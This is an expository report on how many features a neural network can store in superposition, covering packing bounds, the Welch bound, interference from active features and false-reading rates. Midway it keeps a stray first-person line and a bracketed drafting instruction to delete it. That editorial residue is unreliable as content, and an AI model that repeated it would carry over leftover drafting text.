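# What limits the number of features a neural network can store: packing, sparse activity and nonlinear readout

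## What does it mean for a network to store a feature?

A neural network computes with lists of numbers, called vectors. A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector, and a stack of layers then changes that vector step by step until the model can predict the next token. These vectors must encode whatever the model has detected about the text, for example that it is in French or that "bank" means the side of a river. Researchers who study the internals of these networks call such a property a feature.

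Networks seem to store many more than *d* features in a vector with *d* entries. According to the popular packing argument, the number could be exponential in *d* if each feature needs only its own direction, because high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. The geometry is correct, but its relevance to networks depends on what "storing" a feature means.

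### Features as directions

In a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, the relevant vector is the residual stream. Nelson Elhage, on his blog Made of Bugs, describes it as a state, with one vector for each token position, that each layer uses in its computation and then updates. Layers update the state by adding to it. McCormick (2025) compares this to an assembly line on which each component reads from the stream and adds its output back, a picture taken from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). The width, *d*, is the number of entries in the vector, typically in the thousands.

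A feature need not correspond to any single entry. One could rotate every vector in the stream and build the opposite rotation into the weights that read it, and the model would behave exactly as before although every entry had changed. For this reason Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, look for features among the directions of the space. Each feature *i* has a direction *w*ᵢ, here a vector of length 1, and on any given input it has a strength *z*ᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent. The activation vector *x*, the state of the stream at one token, is then a sum with one term per feature:

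*x* = *z*₁*w*₁ + *z*₂*w*₂ + *z*₃*w*₃ + …

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) illustrates this with a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon. The headline's vector should contain terms for tennis, each player, an event in England and a decisive victory, while the term for algebraic geometry has strength zero. The network may need many layers of nonlinear computation to work out that a text is about tennis. Only the last step, representing the result in the vector, is linear, and the formula describes only that step.

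The definition of a feature is not fully settled. Elhage and colleagues considered three options. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because "cat plus car" would count as a feature just as much as "cat" or "car". The second, any property that people understand, is too narrow because a protein-folding model might rely on a chemical structure that nobody has yet described. They tentatively chose the third, a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. For counting features, it is enough to define one as a number that depends on the input and is usually zero.

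The feature count, *N*, is the number of features that have a direction, whether or not they are active. The number of active features in one activation vector is *k*. The activity rate, *p*, is the probability that a given feature is active on a random input. If all features share the same *p*, then *k* averages *pN*. For example, a model with a million features, each active on one token in ten thousand, has about a hundred active at a time. If *N* grows while *p* stays the same, more features are active at once. Very low activity rates are plausible for language. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have information about little-known people, including some of the paper's authors, who presumably come up in fewer than one token in a million.

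Superposition is the case where *N* exceeds *d*. The directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so some pairs must overlap. The overlap of two features is the dot product of their directions. It is 0 if the directions are at right angles, 1 if they coincide and −1 if they are opposite. The coherence of a set of features is the largest absolute overlap between any two of them.

The restriction to sums of directions matters because without it, a single entry of the activation vector could hold any number of features, given enough digits. Elhage and colleagues give a scheme that packs two numbers between 0 and 1 into one. To pack 0.37 and 0.52, keep only the first digit of the first number and write the digits of the second after it, which gives 0.352. They doubt that networks often do this. The code needs near-discontinuous functions that are probably hard to learn, it uses up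 neurons, and the network must unpack the numbers before its mostly linear operations can use them.

### Three features in two dimensions

A plane has room for two directions at right angles. To fit three features into it, place their directions 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel:

*w*₁ = (1, 0), *w*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), *w*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Every pair of features overlaps by −0.5. Elhage and colleagues consider this equilateral triangle the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features.

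A readout is an operation that recovers a feature's value from the activation vector. The simplest readout is the dot product of the vector with the feature's direction. For feature 1, this gives the feature's value, *z*₁, plus two interference terms: *z*₂ times the overlap of features 1 and 2, and *z*₃ times the overlap of features 1 and 3.

Suppose only the first feature is on, at strength 1. The activation vector is (1, 0), and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The second and third features are absent, yet they do not read as zero. A ReLU, the common neural-network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, repairs this completely, and the readings become 1, 0 and 0. With more than one feature on, the repair fails:

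| True strengths | Dot products | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are on at full strength, each is read out at half its value. A weak feature that is on alongside a strong one doesn't appear in the readout. When all three are on at full strength, their directions cancel and the activation vector is the same as when none is on, so no readout can tell the two cases apart.

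In the second and third rows, by contrast, the information survives. If we know that at most two features are on and that strengths are never negative, we can recover the correct strengths by subtracting the smallest dot product from all three and dividing by 1.5, which gives 1, 1 and 0 for the second row and 1, 0.4 and 0 for the third. This readout recovers more from the same geometry than the simpler one does.

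The triangle is also a lucky case because all its overlaps are negative. If five directions are spaced evenly around the plane, each overlaps by 0.31 with its two neighbours and by −0.81 with the other two. When one feature is active at strength 1, its neighbours read 0.31, and a ReLU lets that through. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading before the ReLU removes it. This dot product followed by a cut-off is the one-step threshold readout, and a single ReLU neuron with a negative bias can compute it. The subtraction also lowers the active feature's reading to 0.69, which later weights can scale back up, but any feature whose true strength is below 0.31 is lost.

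A network can read a feature along a different direction from the one it uses to write it. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) call the write direction a representation vector and the read direction a probe vector. They define interference as the dot product of one feature's probe with another feature's representation. For example, if "cat" is written along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), their representations have a dot product of 0.6. The probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe (0, 1.25) gives 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy", so both features can be read without interference even though their representations overlap.

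Under superposition, when the number of features *N* exceeds the number of dimensions *d*, any purely linear readout has some interference, whichever probes the network uses. The probes' responses to the features form an *N*-by-*N* table, with a row for each probe and a column for each feature. Perfect reading would put ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which requires *N* independent rows. But the probes and features are vectors in *d* dimensions, so the table can have at most *d* independent rows.

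### Where the idea came from

The idea that a dense vector can be a sparse sum of other vectors predates large language models. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) studied word embeddings, fixed vectors that a program learns for each word from the words around it. A word like "tie" has one vector but several meanings. They argued that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its separate meanings would have had, where the weights depend on how often each meaning occurs. To test this, they replaced both words in pairs of unrelated words with a single made-up word throughout the corpus, using a different made-up word for each pair, and trained again. When they merged only ten pairs, the made-up words' vectors matched the predicted sums with a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

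They then applied sparse coding, which looks for a set of directions that can rebuild every vector using only a few at a time. In 300 dimensions (*d*), it worked best with about 2,000 directions (*N*) and at most five per word (*k*). For "tie" it found directions for clothing, sports seasons, drawn matches and electrical wiring, and mistakenly one for opera singers. The comparison with a residual stream is loose in one respect, because the senses of "tie" share a vector as a result of averaging over many texts, whereas the active features in a residual stream are all present in one text.

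The term "superposition" came from work on vision. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues examined InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found a neuron that detected cars by looking for windows above wheels. The next layer had no such neuron and instead spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and reasoned that it saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. A side note in the essay gives the packing argument in one sentence about almost orthogonal vectors. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues developed this idea into the superposition hypothesis and showed that small networks trained on artificial data do store features this way.

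### Is a feature really one direction?

Some features take up more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in two-dimensional circles, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use those circles to do calendar arithmetic. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, report that different time-related features form circles, lines and clusters. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites recent studies in which refusal and truthfulness also need several dimensions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim that every feature is a clean linear direction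 "almost certainly false" for transformers, but grants that a direction approximates many features well enough to be useful.

Recent evidence also gives some support to the idea that real features exist. Peng and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, on two text-embedding models. If real features exist, a small dictionary should contain the most common ones, and larger dictionaries should contain them too. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had matches in every larger size they tried, up to 131,072. The remaining 30% or so lacked a match in at least one larger size, and other researchers have found that dictionaries trained from different random starting points differ.

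I think — no single verdict is needed for counting.

[Drafting slip: delete the one-line paragraph above, which breaks the third-person rule. The section continues here.]

The question of how many features a network can store still applies when some features need more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues restate the superposition hypothesis by replacing single directions with small subspaces that are still nearly at right angles to one another. A circle takes up two dimensions where a line takes up one, but the trade-off between dimensions and interference is the same. The calculations below assume single directions because they keep the arithmetic simple.

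### Four meanings of capacity

"How many features can a network store?" is at least four questions, and the sections that follow take them in this order.

The packing argument determines how many unit vectors fit in *d* dimensions when their coherence cannot exceed a chosen limit. In the plane, a limit of 0.5 allows three. This number is purely geometric and does not depend on *k* or on any readout.

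The number of features that can be read back depends on how many are active at once and on the readout. The three directions of the triangle fit in the plane, but a ReLU recovers their values only when one feature is on at a time, while the better readout works with two. Garg and colleagues prove that this gap is general: for the same width and the same number of active features, an unrestricted readout can support more features than a linear one.

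A network does not necessarily learn to store every feature it could, because each one improves its predictions a little but also interferes with the others. Elhage and colleagues describe training as a balance between these two effects, so the number of features worth storing depends on how common and how useful they are. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), for instance, more frequent features tend to be represented better.

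Finally, a network has to compute with the features it stores. A layer that detects "feature 1 and feature 2 together" needs usable readings of both, enough weights and neurons to combine them, and a direction in which to write the result. Interference also affects the weights, and Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, treat this as a central obstacle to explaining a model as a whole rather than one example at a time. A vector may therefore hold more features than the layers around it can use.

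## How many features does the packing argument allow?

In the packing argument, the number of possible features is the number of directions that fit into *d* dimensions if no two overlap by more than a tolerance *e*, the largest overlap that seems harmless. For any fixed *e* above zero, this number grows exponentially with *d*, so a network a few thousand dimensions wide would seem to have room for more features than anyone could list.

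### Who uses the argument

*Quasiorthogonal Dimension*, by Kainen and Kůrková, traces the geometry behind the packing argument to work from the 1950s and 1960s on packing circular caps onto spheres. In 1992 Kůrková and Robert Hecht-Nielsen conjectured that the number of nearly perpendicular vectors grows exponentially with the dimension, and Kainen and Kůrková published a proof a year later. Hecht-Nielsen was already working on vectors that represent the meanings of words.

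Sanderson and Sun (2024) give a popular version of the packing argument in *How might LLMs store facts*, the written edition of a video from Grant Sanderson's mathematics series, 3Blue1Brown. They conclude that a model can store many more ideas than it has dimensions. They suggest that this might explain why performance improves so well with size, since a space with ten times the dimensions has room for far more than ten times the ideas. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* makes the same connection between width, room for features and performance.

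Garg and colleagues prove the strongest version of the packing argument. They show that a layer can store a number of features exponential in its width, and that a linear readout can recover each one to within a small error, provided that few features are active at once. This goes beyond counting directions because it includes a way to read the features. The proof still relies mainly on the count of directions, which takes only a few lines to derive.

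### Deriving the count

Take a vector with *d* entries and toss a coin for each entry to make it either 1/√*d* or −1/√*d*. The vector has length 1. Make a second vector in the same way. Their overlap is a sum of *d* terms, each of which is 1/*d* or −1/*d* with equal probability. The terms mostly cancel, so the overlap is typically around 1/√*d*, which is about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. Much larger overlaps are very rare. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent random terms, shows that the overlap lies outside the range from −*e* to *e* with probability at most

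2 exp(−*de*²/2),

where exp(*x*) stands for 2.718… raised to the power *x*.

Now make *N* vectors. They form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs. The probability that at least one pair breaks the limit is no greater than the number of pairs times the probability for a single pair, which comes to *N*(*N* − 1) exp(−*de*²/2). As long as this is below 1, there is some chance that no pair breaks the limit, and so a set of *N* vectors that all respect it must exist. That is true for *N* up to

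*N* = exp(*de*²/4).

With *d* = 4,096 and *e* = 0.1, for example, the probability that a single pair breaks the limit is at most 2.6 in a billion. The formula gives about 28,000 vectors, which form about 390 million pairs, and 390 million times 2.6 in a billion is about 1.

The table shows the count for three widths. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) lists them as the widths of the smallest GPT-2 model (768), Llama 2 7B (4,096) and GPT-3 (12,288).

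| Width *d* | *e* = 0.05 | *e* = 0.1 | *e* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | under 2 | 7 | 2,200 |
| 4,096 | 13 | 28,000 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 12,288 | 2,200 | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁵³ |

The exponent is proportional to the width and to the square of the tolerance. Tripling the width therefore cubes the count, while doubling the tolerance raises it to the fourth power. Increasing *e* from 0.1 to 0.2 allows pairs of directions to be as close as 78 degrees apart instead of 84. At a width of 4,096, this small change increases the count from 28,000 to 600 million billion.

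At a width of 768 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula guarantees room for only 7 features. This minimum is useless, because the space already has 768 axes exactly at right angles. The guaranteed minimum exceeds the number of axes only when the tolerance is above about 0.19 for a width of 768, 0.09 for 4,096 and 0.055 for 12,288. Below those values, the derivation gives no reason to think that superposition gains anything.

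The limit must hold for *every* pair. If it only has to hold for almost every pair, the count is far larger but means much less. There are 2^*d* vectors with entries of ±1/√*d*, and almost any two of them are nearly perpendicular. A LessWrong post, *binary encoding as a simple explicit construction*, uses these vectors to explain how exponentially many features could share a space, with one string of *d* signs for each feature. But each vector has *d* neighbours that differ from it in a single sign, and its overlap with each of them is 1 − 2/*d*. At a width of 4,096 that is 0.9995, so a dot product can hardly distinguish the two features.

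### How good is the formula?

We can guarantee more vectors by picking them one at a time instead of at random. Each vector rules out only the directions that overlap with it too much, which make up at most roughly exp(−*de*²/2) of the sphere. We can keep adding vectors until the excluded regions cover the whole sphere. Kainen and Kůrková use an argument of this kind to show that at least exp(*de*²/2) vectors fit, which is the square of the random count. For a width of 4,096 and a tolerance of 0.1, this raises the guarantee from 28,000 to about 800 million. For a width of 768, the guarantee rises from 7 to 47, which is still far fewer than the 768 axes.

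Structured sets can do much better than either guarantee when the tolerance is small. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, the axes can be combined with a second set of 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions whose entries are all 1/64 or −1/64. Each direction in the second set has an overlap of size 1/64 with each axis. The combined set therefore has 8,192 directions with a coherence of 1/64, or about 0.016, while the random formula guarantees only one direction at that coherence.

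Luisto searched for good arrangements by computer, using random sampling, random projection and a method that repeatedly nudges vectors away from one another. In the best set of 8,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, no two vectors overlapped by more than 0.082. The maximum at that width for a tolerance of 0.1 is therefore at least 8,000, while the formula gives 7. Nobody knows how much higher the maximum is, because the problem is closely related to packing spheres in high dimensions, which mathematicians have solved in very few cases.

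Popular accounts usually credit the exponential growth to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. This 1984 theorem shows that one can map a set of points into fewer dimensions while roughly preserving the distances between them. Applied to perpendicular vectors, it produces nearly perpendicular ones. The lemma has to hold for any set of points, and its guarantee for this use is weak. Luisto calculates that for a width of 768 and a tolerance of one third, it guarantees 13 vectors. The coin-toss derivation guarantees nearly two billion for the same width and tolerance.

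In the other direction, the number cannot be very much larger than exponential. Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, proves that it is at most

exp(*C* *de*² log(1/*e*))

for some constant *C*, if *e* is below one half and at least 1/√*N*. Apart from the constant, the exponent differs from the one in the lower bounds only by the factor log(1/*e*), which is 2.3 for a tolerance of 0.1. This settles how the count grows with width once the tolerance is fixed. It does not give a maximum for GPT-2 or Llama, because the theorem leaves the value of *C* open. Engels and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of their own for features that occupy several dimensions each.

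Another limit has no unknown constant. If *N* unit vectors in *d* dimensions have coherence *e*, then

*e*² ≥ (*N* − *d*) / (*d*(*N* − 1)).

This is the Welch bound, and it follows from a lemma in Alon's paper. When *N* is much larger than *d*, the right-hand side is close to 1/*d*, so the coherence cannot fall much below 1/√*d*. That floor is 0.036 for a width of 768, 0.016 for 4,096 and 0.009 for 12,288. If the tolerance is below this floor, the number of directions does not grow exponentially. In 4,096 dimensions, a tolerance of 0.01 allows at most about 6,900 directions, less than twice the width.

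The same calculation also shows that the average squared overlap over all pairs must be at least the right-hand side of the formula. Most pairs can therefore be nearly orthogonal only if the few remaining pairs overlap enough to keep the average at or above that value.

### Ten thousand vectors in 100 dimensions

A demonstration in the 3Blue1Brown video went wrong in this way. Sanderson generated 10,000 random vectors in 100 dimensions and ran an optimiser that nudged them towards right angles with one another. The plot seemed to show every pair at an angle between 89 and 91 degrees.

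In the written edition, Sanderson and Sun correct the mistake. The optimiser had pushed some pairs to overlaps near 1 or −1. The cost function barely penalised these pairs, and there were too few of them to notice at the edges of the plot. Luisto, whose experiments were partly inspired by the video, gives a similar explanation: the optimiser minimised the average similarity, which produced good averages but extreme outliers.

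In 100 dimensions, the Welch bound permits at most 103 vectors if every pair must be between 89 and 91 degrees apart, which means an overlap of at most 0.0175. When there are many more vectors than dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least about 0.1. Among any 10,000 vectors in this space, for example, at least one pair must overlap by 0.0995 or more, so the angle between them is at most 84.3 degrees or at least 95.7 degrees.

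The averaged form of the bound gives a minimum number of bad pairs, meaning pairs outside the range from 89 to 91 degrees. Ten thousand vectors form about 50 million pairs, and at least 480,000 of these must have been bad, even if each bad pair had the largest possible overlap. That is under 1% of the total, so the bad pairs would be easy to miss on a plot. A plot would also look nearly perfect if 100 vectors lay on each of the 100 axes. In that case 99% of the pairs would be exactly at right angles and the vectors in the other 495,000 pairs would coincide, so the arrangement would have room for only 100 features.

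The number of nearly perpendicular vectors grows exponentially with dimension, as Sanderson and Sun say, but the tolerance has to be much looser for 100 dimensions. In Luisto's experiments, the best set of 8,000 vectors in 128 dimensions had a largest overlap of 0.25 between any two vectors, an angle of 76 degrees.

Sanderson and Sun also cite calculations by a viewer, Nick Yoder, who finds that GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions hold well over 40 billion vectors if angles may go down to 85 degrees. This is plausible, since the random formula guarantees about 14 billion and Kainen and Kůrková's better guarantee is about 2 × 10²⁰. But for the same width and a limit of 89 degrees, the random formula gives fewer than 3, even though both limits count as "nearly perpendicular" in ordinary speech.

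### Choosing the tolerance

The count therefore depends mostly on the tolerance, which the packing argument does not supply. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) tries to obtain it from real models. For each model, Guha measured the similarity between every pair of token embeddings, the vectors with which the model starts processing each token. Most pairs are unrelated and have similarities near zero, while related tokens such as "cat" and "cats" are more similar. Guha set the tolerance at the mean similarity plus two standard deviations, as a rough boundary between accidental and meaningful similarity. For Llama 2 7B, this gives 0.0645.

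The number of directions this tolerance allows depends heavily on the formula. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma with a standard constant gives about 8. Guha got 277 by fitting the constant to simulated random vectors instead. Guha then used an optimiser to spread vectors apart, fitted a new formula to the results and got about 40 million.

The figure of 277 is certainly too low as a maximum, since Llama 2 7B has 4,096 orthogonal axes. Guha rejects it because the model has 32,000 token embeddings, but this reason is less convincing. Some pairs of embeddings exceed the cut-off of two standard deviations, so the full set of 32,000 does not meet the tolerance.

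Guha's optimiser handled at most 32,000 vectors at a time, so the figure of 40 million extrapolates the trend more than a thousandfold. A simpler version of the formula, which also fits the simulations well, gives about 2 billion for the same model. At a width of 8,192, raising the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.09 multiplies Guha's estimate by nearly a million. Guha acknowledges that the absolute values are unreliable and recommends using them only to compare models. Guha also notes that a model with room for 40 million directions has not necessarily learned 40 million features.

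Taking the tolerance from embeddings has a more basic problem. The similarities between embeddings show how the model has arranged one set of vectors, not how much overlap its later layers can tolerate. In some models, the embeddings are not close to perpendicular. Luisto found an average similarity between token embeddings of 0.27 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.44 in one version of BERT, an older language model. Guha excludes models of this kind because such large values lead to absurd counts. For example, with a tolerance of 0.25 and a width of 2,048, the formula gives 2 × 10²⁰ directions.

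A better-founded tolerance would have to come from how the network uses its features, which the packing count does not account for. The count limits the overlap between each pair of features, but reading one feature picks up interference from all the other active ones. Garg and colleagues therefore make their tolerance smaller as the number of active features grows.

The count also assumes that a network reads each feature along the same direction it uses to write it. If the read and write directions can differ, the write directions do not have to be nearly perpendicular. Garg and colleagues construct sets of features that a linear readout can recover even though their write directions all point almost the same way.

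Noise also makes it harder to tell which features are present as the number of features grows. Suppose every entry of the activation vector carries a small random error with standard deviation σ. Each feature's reading then has an error of about the same size, and if these errors are close to independent, the largest among *N* readings is roughly σ√(2 log *N*). That is about 4.5σ for 28,000 features and 9σ for 6 × 10¹⁷. The threshold that separates present features from absent ones has to rise accordingly, even when no other feature is active.

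The count also does not distinguish useful features from useless ones, and it rests on the assumption that all overlap is harmful. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* points to an older view of distributed representations, in which overlap between related features is useful. If "cat" and "dog" have similar directions, a later layer's response to one will partly carry over to the other. Spreading all directions as far apart as possible would remove that benefit.

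## How much do active features disturb one another?

The packing count does not account for how interference from the active features adds up. The total depends on the number of active features, *k*, and hardly at all on the number of stored features, *N*.

### What an absent feature reads

Each feature here has a coin-toss direction, as in the packing count, and *k* features chosen at random are active at strength 1. The dot product of the activation vector with the direction of an inactive feature is then pure interference, the sum of that direction's overlaps with the *k* active directions.

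Each overlap contributes *d* terms of size 1/*d* with random signs, so the whole reading has *kd* such terms and averages zero. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that mean, is 1/*d*² for a single term. The variances of independent terms add, so the variance of the reading is

*kd* × 1/*d*² = *k*/*d*.

When *k* features are active in *d* dimensions, the interference has a standard deviation, or typical size, of √(*k*/*d*). In 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.095 with 37 active features and 0.156 with 100.

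*N* does not appear in this formula, so an absent feature picks up the same amount of interference whether the network stores five thousand features or five billion, as long as the same number are active.

Geometrically, the activation vector is a sum of *k* nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1, so its squared length is about *k*. An unrelated direction captures, on average, 1/*d* of that squared length. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact distribution for directions whose entries are drawn from a bell curve. Once the activation vector is fixed, the readings of the absent features are independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation equal to the activation vector's length divided by √*d*.

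If the active features have different strengths, the sum of their squared strengths replaces *k*, so one feature at strength 10 disturbs the others as much as a hundred features at strength 1.

Making the whole activation vector longer does not help, because it magnifies the signal and the interference by the same factor (Vompa, 2026, *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*). Many transformers rescale the vector to a fixed length before a layer reads it. If that length is √*d* and *k* features are active, the readout for an absent feature is about 1 in size, whatever *k* is, and the readout for an active feature is about √(*d*/*k*). Each additional active feature therefore weakens the readouts of the others. In 4,096 dimensions, an active feature's readout is about 10.5 when 37 features are active and 6.4 when 100 are.

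### From interference to false readings

Suppose the network treats a feature as present when its reading is above one half. An absent feature then causes a false reading whenever its interference exceeds one half. Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the packing count, bounds the probability of this by exp(−*d*/(8*k*)). With *N* features, the expected number of false readings is therefore at most

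*N* exp(−*d*/(8*k*)).

This is where *N* comes in. It does not make the interference any larger, but it multiplies the chances that some absent feature gets an unusually large dose. The bound stays below 1 as long as *k* is below

*d*/(8 ln *N*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a width of 4,096 and a million features, this comes to 37 active features.

The bound is somewhat pessimistic. A sum of so many coin tosses closely follows a bell curve, which gives a better estimate of the expected number. The table shows the bound and this estimate for a million features in 4,096 dimensions.

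| Active features *k* | Typical interference | Upper bound on false readings | Bell-curve estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.070 | 0.000008 | 0.0000004 |
| 37 | 0.095 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.110 | 36 | 3 |
| 74 | 0.134 | 990 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 6,000 | 690 |

Doubling the number of active features from 37 to 74 multiplies the expected number of false readings by about 1,400. At *k* = 100, seven out of eight features read as present are actually absent.

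The number of stored features, *N*, matters far less than the number active at once, *k*. With 37 active features, increasing *N* from a million to a billion would raise the number of false readings from 0.07 to about 70. Reducing *k* by about a third, to 24, would bring it back below 0.07.

Li and colleagues show that a tighter bound could not lower the 8 in the formula. For random directions and a cut-off at one half, they prove that errors disappear at a width of 8*k* ln(*N* − *k*), in the limit where *k* and *N*/*k* both become large. The expected number of errors goes to zero if the width is any fixed percentage above this value, and to infinity if it is any fixed percentage below.

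Vompa tested the bell-curve estimate at smaller sizes, using widths from 64 to 512 and 512 to 4,096 features, of which 2 to 24 were active. Vompa ran 40,000 trials for each combination. The estimate was close to the observed failure rate where failures were rare, which is the range that matters for reliable reading.

A readout can also miss an active feature. The readout for an active feature is 1 plus the interference from the other *k* − 1 active features, and the network misses the feature if this total falls below one half. Each active feature is about as likely to be missed as each absent feature is to cause a false reading, but there are far fewer active features. At *k* = 100, the expected number of misses is 0.07, compared with 690 false readings.

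This imbalance is a reason to raise the cut-off. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 reduces the false readings from 690 to about four, while the network misses about three of the 100 active features. Li and colleagues derive a formula for the best cut-off. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the best cut-off is near 0.65, which raises the limit from 37 active features to about 62. The gain approaches a factor of four when ln *k* is tiny compared with ln *N*. It depends on every active feature having strength 1, because a cut-off of 0.7 will usually miss a feature whose true strength is 0.6.

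All of this concerns whether a feature is present. Reading its strength accurately is much more expensive, because the tolerated error enters the formula squared. Vompa derives a width that is enough to read all *N* features to within an error *ε*, with a probability of failure of at most *δ*:

*d* = (2*k*/*ε*²) ln(2*N*/*δ*).

With a million features, a width of 4,096 and a 1% chance of failure, this allows 26 active features if errors can be as large as 0.5, but only one if they can be no larger than 0.1.

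### Would better packing help?

So far the directions have been random. For large *N*, careful arrangements barely reduce the interference, even though the previous section showed that they can have much lower coherence than random ones.

When the active set is random and much smaller than *N*, the average squared interference is about *k* times the average squared overlap between two features. The average squared overlap is at least (*N* − *d*) / (*d*(*N* − 1)) for any arrangement of the features (see the previous section).

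Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a short proof of the minimum total squared overlap between different features. The proof puts the overlaps of all features in an *N*-by-*N* table. Each feature overlaps completely with itself, so the diagonal entries are all ones and add up to *N*. The table's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes, also add up to *N*. At most *d* of them differ from zero, because the feature directions lie in *d* dimensions. The squares of all the entries in the table have the same sum as the squares of the eigenvalues. This sum is smallest when the *d* eigenvalues are equal, at *N*/*d* each, which makes it *N*²/*d*. Subtracting the *N* ones on the diagonal leaves at least *N*(*N* − *d*)/*d* for the overlaps between different features. Dividing by the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs gives an average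 squared overlap of at least (*N* − *d*)/(*d*(*N* − 1)).

The average squared overlap between random directions in *d* dimensions is 1/*d*. The best arrangement of 8,192 features in 4,096 dimensions halves this value. With 40,960 features, the best arrangement has 90% of the random value, and with a million it has 99.6%, so perfect packing reduces the typical (root-mean-square) interference by only 0.2%.

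The average alone doesn't determine how many false readings occur, because they come from unusually large sums, and a good arrangement has no unusually large overlaps. Suppose every overlap had a size of exactly 1/64, close to the lowest coherence possible for a million features at this width, and were equally likely to be positive or negative. It would then take about 41 active features, rather than 37, to produce 0.07 false readings. The gain is small because a sum of dozens of overlaps has much the same distribution however well the directions are packed. Packing matters a great deal when only one feature is active, because the interference is then a single overlap.

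Using separate directions for reading and writing can reduce the squared error of a purely linear readout without making it any better at detecting which features are present. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, whose directions are spread as evenly as possible, Shi and colleagues show that the best reading directions reduce this error by a factor of *N*/*d*, or 244 for a million features in 4,096 dimensions. These reading directions are the writing directions made 244 times shorter, so every reading shrinks towards zero, and active features read about 0.004. The error falls because a linear readout of so many features has the least squared error when its outputs stay close to the average. But the cut-off for detecting a feature has to shrink along with the readings, so the same absent features end up above it.

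The lower limit on overlap also doesn't determine how overlap is distributed among pairs of features. A network can assign large overlaps to features that are never active together, which is one reason this report later considers active sets that are not random.

### How many features are active at once?

To turn the limit *k* = *d*/(8 ln *N*) into a limit on *N*, we have to assume how *k* changes as the network stores more features, and different assumptions give completely different answers.

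If the number of active features, *k*, stays the same however many features the network stores, the number stored, *N*, can be as large as exp(*d*/(8*k*)).

| Active features *k* | *N* at width 4,096 | *N* at width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 10²² | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| 20 | 1 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10²² |
| 50 | 28,000 | 8 × 10⁸ |
| 100 | 167 | 28,000 |

Doubling the width squares the number of features. The number grows exponentially, as in the packing argument, but with *d*/*k* in the exponent. For *k* = 50 and a width of 4,096, it is 28,000, the same as the random packing formula gave for a tolerance of 0.1. The two formulas agree whenever the tolerance *e* satisfies *e*² = 1/(2*k*), so the number of active features sets the tolerance, which the packing argument left open. Fifty overlaps of 0.1 would add up to 5 if they all had the same sign, ten times the cut-off. The features are still readable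 because typical overlaps are much smaller than 0.1 and the positive and negative ones mostly cancel.

For 100 active features at a width of 4,096, the formula gives only 167 features, far fewer than the 4,096 that could each have their own axis. With the cut-off at one half, superposition can store more than 4,096 features at this width only if fewer than about 62 are active at once. If more are active, storing that many features leads to errors or requires a better readout.

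**A fixed activity rate.** It seems odd, however, to assume that *k* stays the same as *N* grows. If a network learns to represent another million properties of text, some of them will be present in any given sentence. The simplest alternative is that every feature has the same activity rate, *p*, whatever the total. Then *k* averages *pN*, and the limit becomes

*d* = 8*pN* ln *N*.

The number of features *N* now grows almost in proportion to the width *d*. If each feature is active on one token in ten thousand, a width of 4,096 allows about 397,000 features and a width of 8,192 about 756,000, slightly less than twice as many. Making features rarer raises the limit much more than adding width does. At a width of 4,096, the limit is about 30 million features if each is active on one token in a million, but only about 5,900, not many more than the number of dimensions, if each is active on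 one in a hundred.

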